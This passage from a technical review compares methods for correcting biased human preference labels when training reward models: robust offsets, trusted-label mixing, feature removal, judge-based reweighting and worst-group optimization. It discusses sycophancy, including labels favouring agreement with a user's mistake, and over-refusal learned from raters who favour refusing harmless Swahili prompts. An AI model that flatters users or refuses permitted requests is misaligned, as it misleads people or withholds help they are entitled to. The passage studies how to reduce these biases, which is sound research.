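This method helps with a few extreme errors, but it can make a common bias worse. In the Sydney example, 60 of 100 biased labels favor agreeing with the user's mistake, which gives agreement a lead of 0.41 under ordinary training. With λ at 0.1, the lead grows to 2.64. All the labels start with the same limited pull, so the 60 outweigh the 40 correct ones, which the method in effect treats as outliers. The lead grows until it is so large that the 60 barely pull anymore.

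The paper's theorem excludes such cases. It bounds the squared error of the learned rewards by a constant times

(number of corrupted labels + number of prompt–response combinations) / number of comparisons.

The bound shrinks toward zero only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the data, so collecting more labels doesn't help if a fixed share of them is wrong.

The theorem also shows only that ordinary training tolerates a small number of bad labels when data are plentiful. With the penalty it assumes, each unit of offset adds exactly 1 to a pair's loss but always reduces the rest of that loss by less than 1. The best offset is therefore zero for every pair, which makes the method the same as ordinary training.

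Bukharin and colleagues tested larger offsets on simulated robots. When they flipped the clearest quarter of comparisons, ordinary training reached 8–21% of the reward achieved by training on the true rewards, and the robust method reached 16–26%. They also trained Llama-2 7B on two public datasets without adding errors. Another AI model then compared its responses with those of the starting model on 800 prompts per dataset. The robust method raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries of Reddit posts. It gave offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. These gains suggest that real datasets contain scattered errors worth discounting, but none of the tests involved a bias that affected most labels of one kind.

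### Using a small set of trusted labels

A trusted sample can reveal a bias without any assumption about groups. Suppose experts relabel a random 100 of the 960 recorded comparisons on harmless Swahili prompts and choose the answer in 77. The original raters chose it in 47 of the same pairs but in about 45% of the others. This suggests the sample is slightly too favorable to answers, so the developer should lower the experts' 77% a little. The developer uses the raters' labels only to judge how unusual the sample is, so their bias cancels out, whatever its size or direction.

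How far to lower the estimate depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree. The 100 expert labels alone would estimate the share with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Correcting for nearly the whole difference would raise this to 4.6 points, because the raters' mistakes add noise. Correcting for about 40% of the difference works best here and gives a standard error of 3.8 points. That is about as precise as 132 expert labels alone, so the biased labels add as much precision as 32 more expert labels would.

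(The estimate would center on 75%, not the true 80%, because the experts relabeled only recorded pairs, and the Swahili raters had skipped some in which the answer should have won.)

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this idea to training. Training changes a model in small steps, each based on a gradient, the direction in which a batch of examples pushes the parameters. Their method combines three gradients:

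a × (trusted labels) + b × (biased labels on a large batch) + (1 − a − b) × (biased labels on the trusted batch).

If B is the average error that biased labels cause in the gradient, the combination has an average error of (1 − a)B. Setting a to 1 removes the bias completely, and earlier methods required this. But it also limits precision, because the noise in the small trusted batch remains however many biased labels the developer adds. With plenty of biased labels, the choice that minimizes the expected squared error is

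a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where n is the number of trusted labels and S is the part of their noise that the biased labels can't predict.

For the Swahili share, where the wrong labels cause a bias of 30 points, the formula gives an a of about 0.985 and leaves less than half a point of bias. If the bias were only 3 points and S the same, a would be 0.40, and the method would leave 1.8 points of bias in exchange for less noise. This is good for overall accuracy, but it means small systematic biases can survive. A theorem shows that training gets close to a point where the true loss is flat, up to an error that includes the remaining bias.

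Frankel and colleagues tested their method on reward models. In the main experiment they flipped labels at random, which adds noise but not systematic bias. With 1% of labels trusted and a fifth of the others flipped, their method was 77% accurate, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. A more relevant experiment replaced the flipped labels with labels from other reward models, whose mistakes often concerned length or formatting, and kept 5% of the human labels as the trusted set.

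| Source of the biased labels | Agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained reward model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, adding labels from an untrained model raised accuracy by 5 points over the trusted labels alone, even though those labels should contain almost no information about people's preferences. Part of the benefit probably comes from something other than the information in the added labels. For example, giving the trusted labels less weight may keep the model from fitting their noise.

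In these experiments, the trusted labels came from ordinary human annotators and the biased ones from AI models. A developer could use the same method with trusted labels from experts and biased ones from hurried annotators. But if the trusted labels share the bias, the method will estimate a small B and rely even more on the biased labels.

### Removing the features behind the bias

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to keep the source of the bias out of the reward model's input. They assume that a text arises from hidden factors, some of which vary with a known marker of the bias, such as length or a phrase expressing agreement, while the rest are statistically independent of it. Their method learns to separate the two kinds and trains the reward model only on the independent factors.

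To do this, the researchers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Its loss has three parts:

reconstruction error + departure from the expected distribution of the factors + dependence between the "clean" factors and the marker.

With unlimited data, a model that fits the distribution of texts and markers provably recovers all the information in the independent factors. The proof requires that the marker take at least two values and that changing it affect every pattern that involves the biased factors.

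A second theorem applies when the developer has labels from several annotators but no marker. It assumes that each annotator's reward depends on all the legitimate factors and some illegitimate ones, and that no illegitimate factor influences every annotator. The legitimate factors are then the ones that influence every annotator. In the Sydney example, the method would fail if every annotator liked agreement, because it would count agreement as legitimate.

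The experiments test only the version with a known marker. To test sycophancy, Ng and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the training data so that it usually accompanied the correct response, then weakened this link in the test data. The worst accuracy across the tests was 63% with their method, 47% with an ordinary reward model and 49% with random scores. In a similar test with product reviews, the figures were 60%, 31% and 49%. The labels were correct throughout, so the bias in these experiments is more like the keyword that Hahm and colleagues planted than like mislabeling.

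On the product reviews, most of the gain in worst accuracy came from using the autoencoder rather than from removing the biased factors. The ordinary reward model had a worst accuracy of 31%, and a reward model that used all the autoencoder's factors, including the biased ones, reached 55%. Removing the biased factors raised it to 60% and reduced a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

The choice of marker is critical. If a developer used response type as the marker in the Swahili example, the reward model could no longer distinguish answers from refusals. This would remove the bias, but the model could also no longer favor refusing risky requests. If the marker were the language of the prompt, the model would have to use one rule for both languages. The English labels would then outweigh the biased Swahili ones, and the answer's lead on harmless prompts would be 1.05, the same as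 when two groups of annotators judge the same kinds of prompts. Using language as the marker works as long as the right choice between answering and refusing doesn't depend on the language.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge to estimate the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then give the label a weight of

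w = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the threshold at which the judge's suspicion starts to matter and k controls how sharply the weight falls. The reward model treats the annotator's chance of preferring A to B as σ(w[s(A) − s(B)]). A weight near zero means that the choice reveals almost nothing about the scores.

When two responses have equal scores, each label shifts the scores in proportion to its weight. If three biased labels oppose each correct one, the correct response will score higher only if correct labels weigh more than three times as much as biased ones. In the Sydney example, where biased labels outnumber correct ones 60 to 40, correct labels have to weigh more than 1.5 times as much.

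The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first piece of information. Each preference pair consisted of the right answer and an answer that showed the bias, and simulated annotators often chose the biased one. Before training, the language model gave the right answer 42% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Right answers after ordinary training | Right answers after weighted training |
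|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These large effects depend on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, weighting raised the share of right answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used some correct labels. They used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types that the judge got backward, and chose k and θ on further labeled data.

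Every pair contained one right answer and one biased answer, so a judge that could spot the biased answer could also identify the right one. The main baselines used fixed or random weights. A comparison with training directly on the judge's choices would show whether the annotators' labels contributed anything. The method has no formal guarantee, and a judge that shares the annotators' bias would give less weight to the correct labels.

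### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF and group robust preference optimization, two methods from 2024, start from the idea that a single model may serve some groups badly. MaxMin-RLHF learns several reward models and trains the language model to maximize the reward of the group that benefits least. Group robust preference optimization minimizes the largest loss that any group has:

minimize, over all models, the maximum over groups of (average loss on the group's labels).

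This method assumes that each group's labels reflect what the group really wants. If one group's labels are biased, the method can move the model in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, two groups of annotators judge the same kinds of English prompts. Group A is careful, while group B gives a fifth of the judgments and has the same bias as the Swahili raters. Ordinary training on the pooled labels gives the answer a lead of 1.05 on harmless prompts, with an average loss of 0.51 for group A and 0.64 for group B. Minimizing the larger loss makes both losses 0.56 but cuts the answer's lead to 0.45, even further from the correct 1.39. If group B's labels instead reflected real caution, this would be a reasonable compromise.

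The method can do little about a bias that all the groups share. In their experiment with signatures, Ferrara and colleagues tested a related method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. It removed only 4–18% of the shift that ordinary training caused. On MultiPref, it didn't shorten responses.

Ferrara and colleagues also tried a method that sorts annotators into types, trains a separate model for each type and combines the models to protect the worst-off type. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into one type, although there were three groups of 20. It removed 61% of the shift toward Black-coded names, for which one group had the opposite bias, but only 9% of the shift toward women's names, which all three groups favored. They attribute the 61% to averaging models with opposite biases.

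### Combining and comparing the methods

A fairness constraint combines most naturally with an estimated tilt. Assuming equality between languages, a developer can estimate the average tilt, as with the correction of 1.30 in the Swahili example. Ferrara and colleagues already let the developer set a target rate for the attribute, and they suggest estimating the right level from a few annotators known to be unbiased.

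Trusted labels would also work well with a constraint, since the audit described earlier needs them anyway. The constraint would help most when there are too few expert labels to correct each language separately.

An AI judge's weights are compatible with equal opportunity if, within each language, all labels in favor of the answer get the same weight. The weight then cancels out of the acceptance rate, just as β₊ does. If the weights depend on the prompt, the equal opportunity constraint may exclude the best reward model.

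Other combinations make less sense. The constraint depends on labels that favor the answer in Swahili, and offsets for rare errors would limit the influence of those labels. The constraint also relies on the clean group to outweigh the biased group's labels, but protecting the worst-off group gives a biased group's labels more influence.

Schumann and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, and found that estimating the bias worked better than choosing a group at random. But choosing a group at random is a crude version of demographic parity, and their task was choosing applicants. None of the experiments in this section included a reward model trained under equal opportunity. They also used different datasets and biases, so their results can't show which method works best. The table compares the methods' assumptions instead.

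| Method | What the developer must know | Bias it can correct | Guarantee | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | One group's labels are clean, p and η are equal, and which way any wrong labels lean | Missing or wrong labels in the other group | Best ranking with unlimited data, if the two inequalities hold | Excludes the best model and can do more harm than the bias |
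| Estimated gap between groups | True averages are equal, and one group's feedback is accurate | An even shift in the other group's feedback | Shrinking average loss, though not for the algorithm as published | Removes a real difference between the groups |
| Tilt for each annotator | The attribute that annotators favor and its right rate | A preference for that attribute | Finds differences between annotators' tilts, but not the average | Keeps the starting model's bias or removes a justified preference |
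| Offsets for rare errors | Few labels are wrong | Scattered errors | Shrinking error if wrong labels grow more slowly than the data, as in ordinary training | Treats correct labels as outliers and strengthens the bias |
| Small trusted set | Some labels are correct and representative | Any bias that the trusted labels don't share | No bias in the gradient if a = 1, and a bounded error otherwise | Learns the bias of the trusted labels |
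| Removal of biased features | A marker of the bias, or that no bias affects every annotator | Reliance on features linked to the bias | Recovers the other features with unlimited data | Discards legitimate reasons or keeps a shared bias |
| Lower weight for suspect labels | An AI judge can recognize the bias | Any bias the judge recognizes | None | Has no effect, or strengthens a bias that the judge shares |
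| Protection of the worst-off group | Each group's labels express what it wants | Neglect of a group with different preferences | Smallest possible maximum loss on the recorded labels | Moves the model toward the biased labels |
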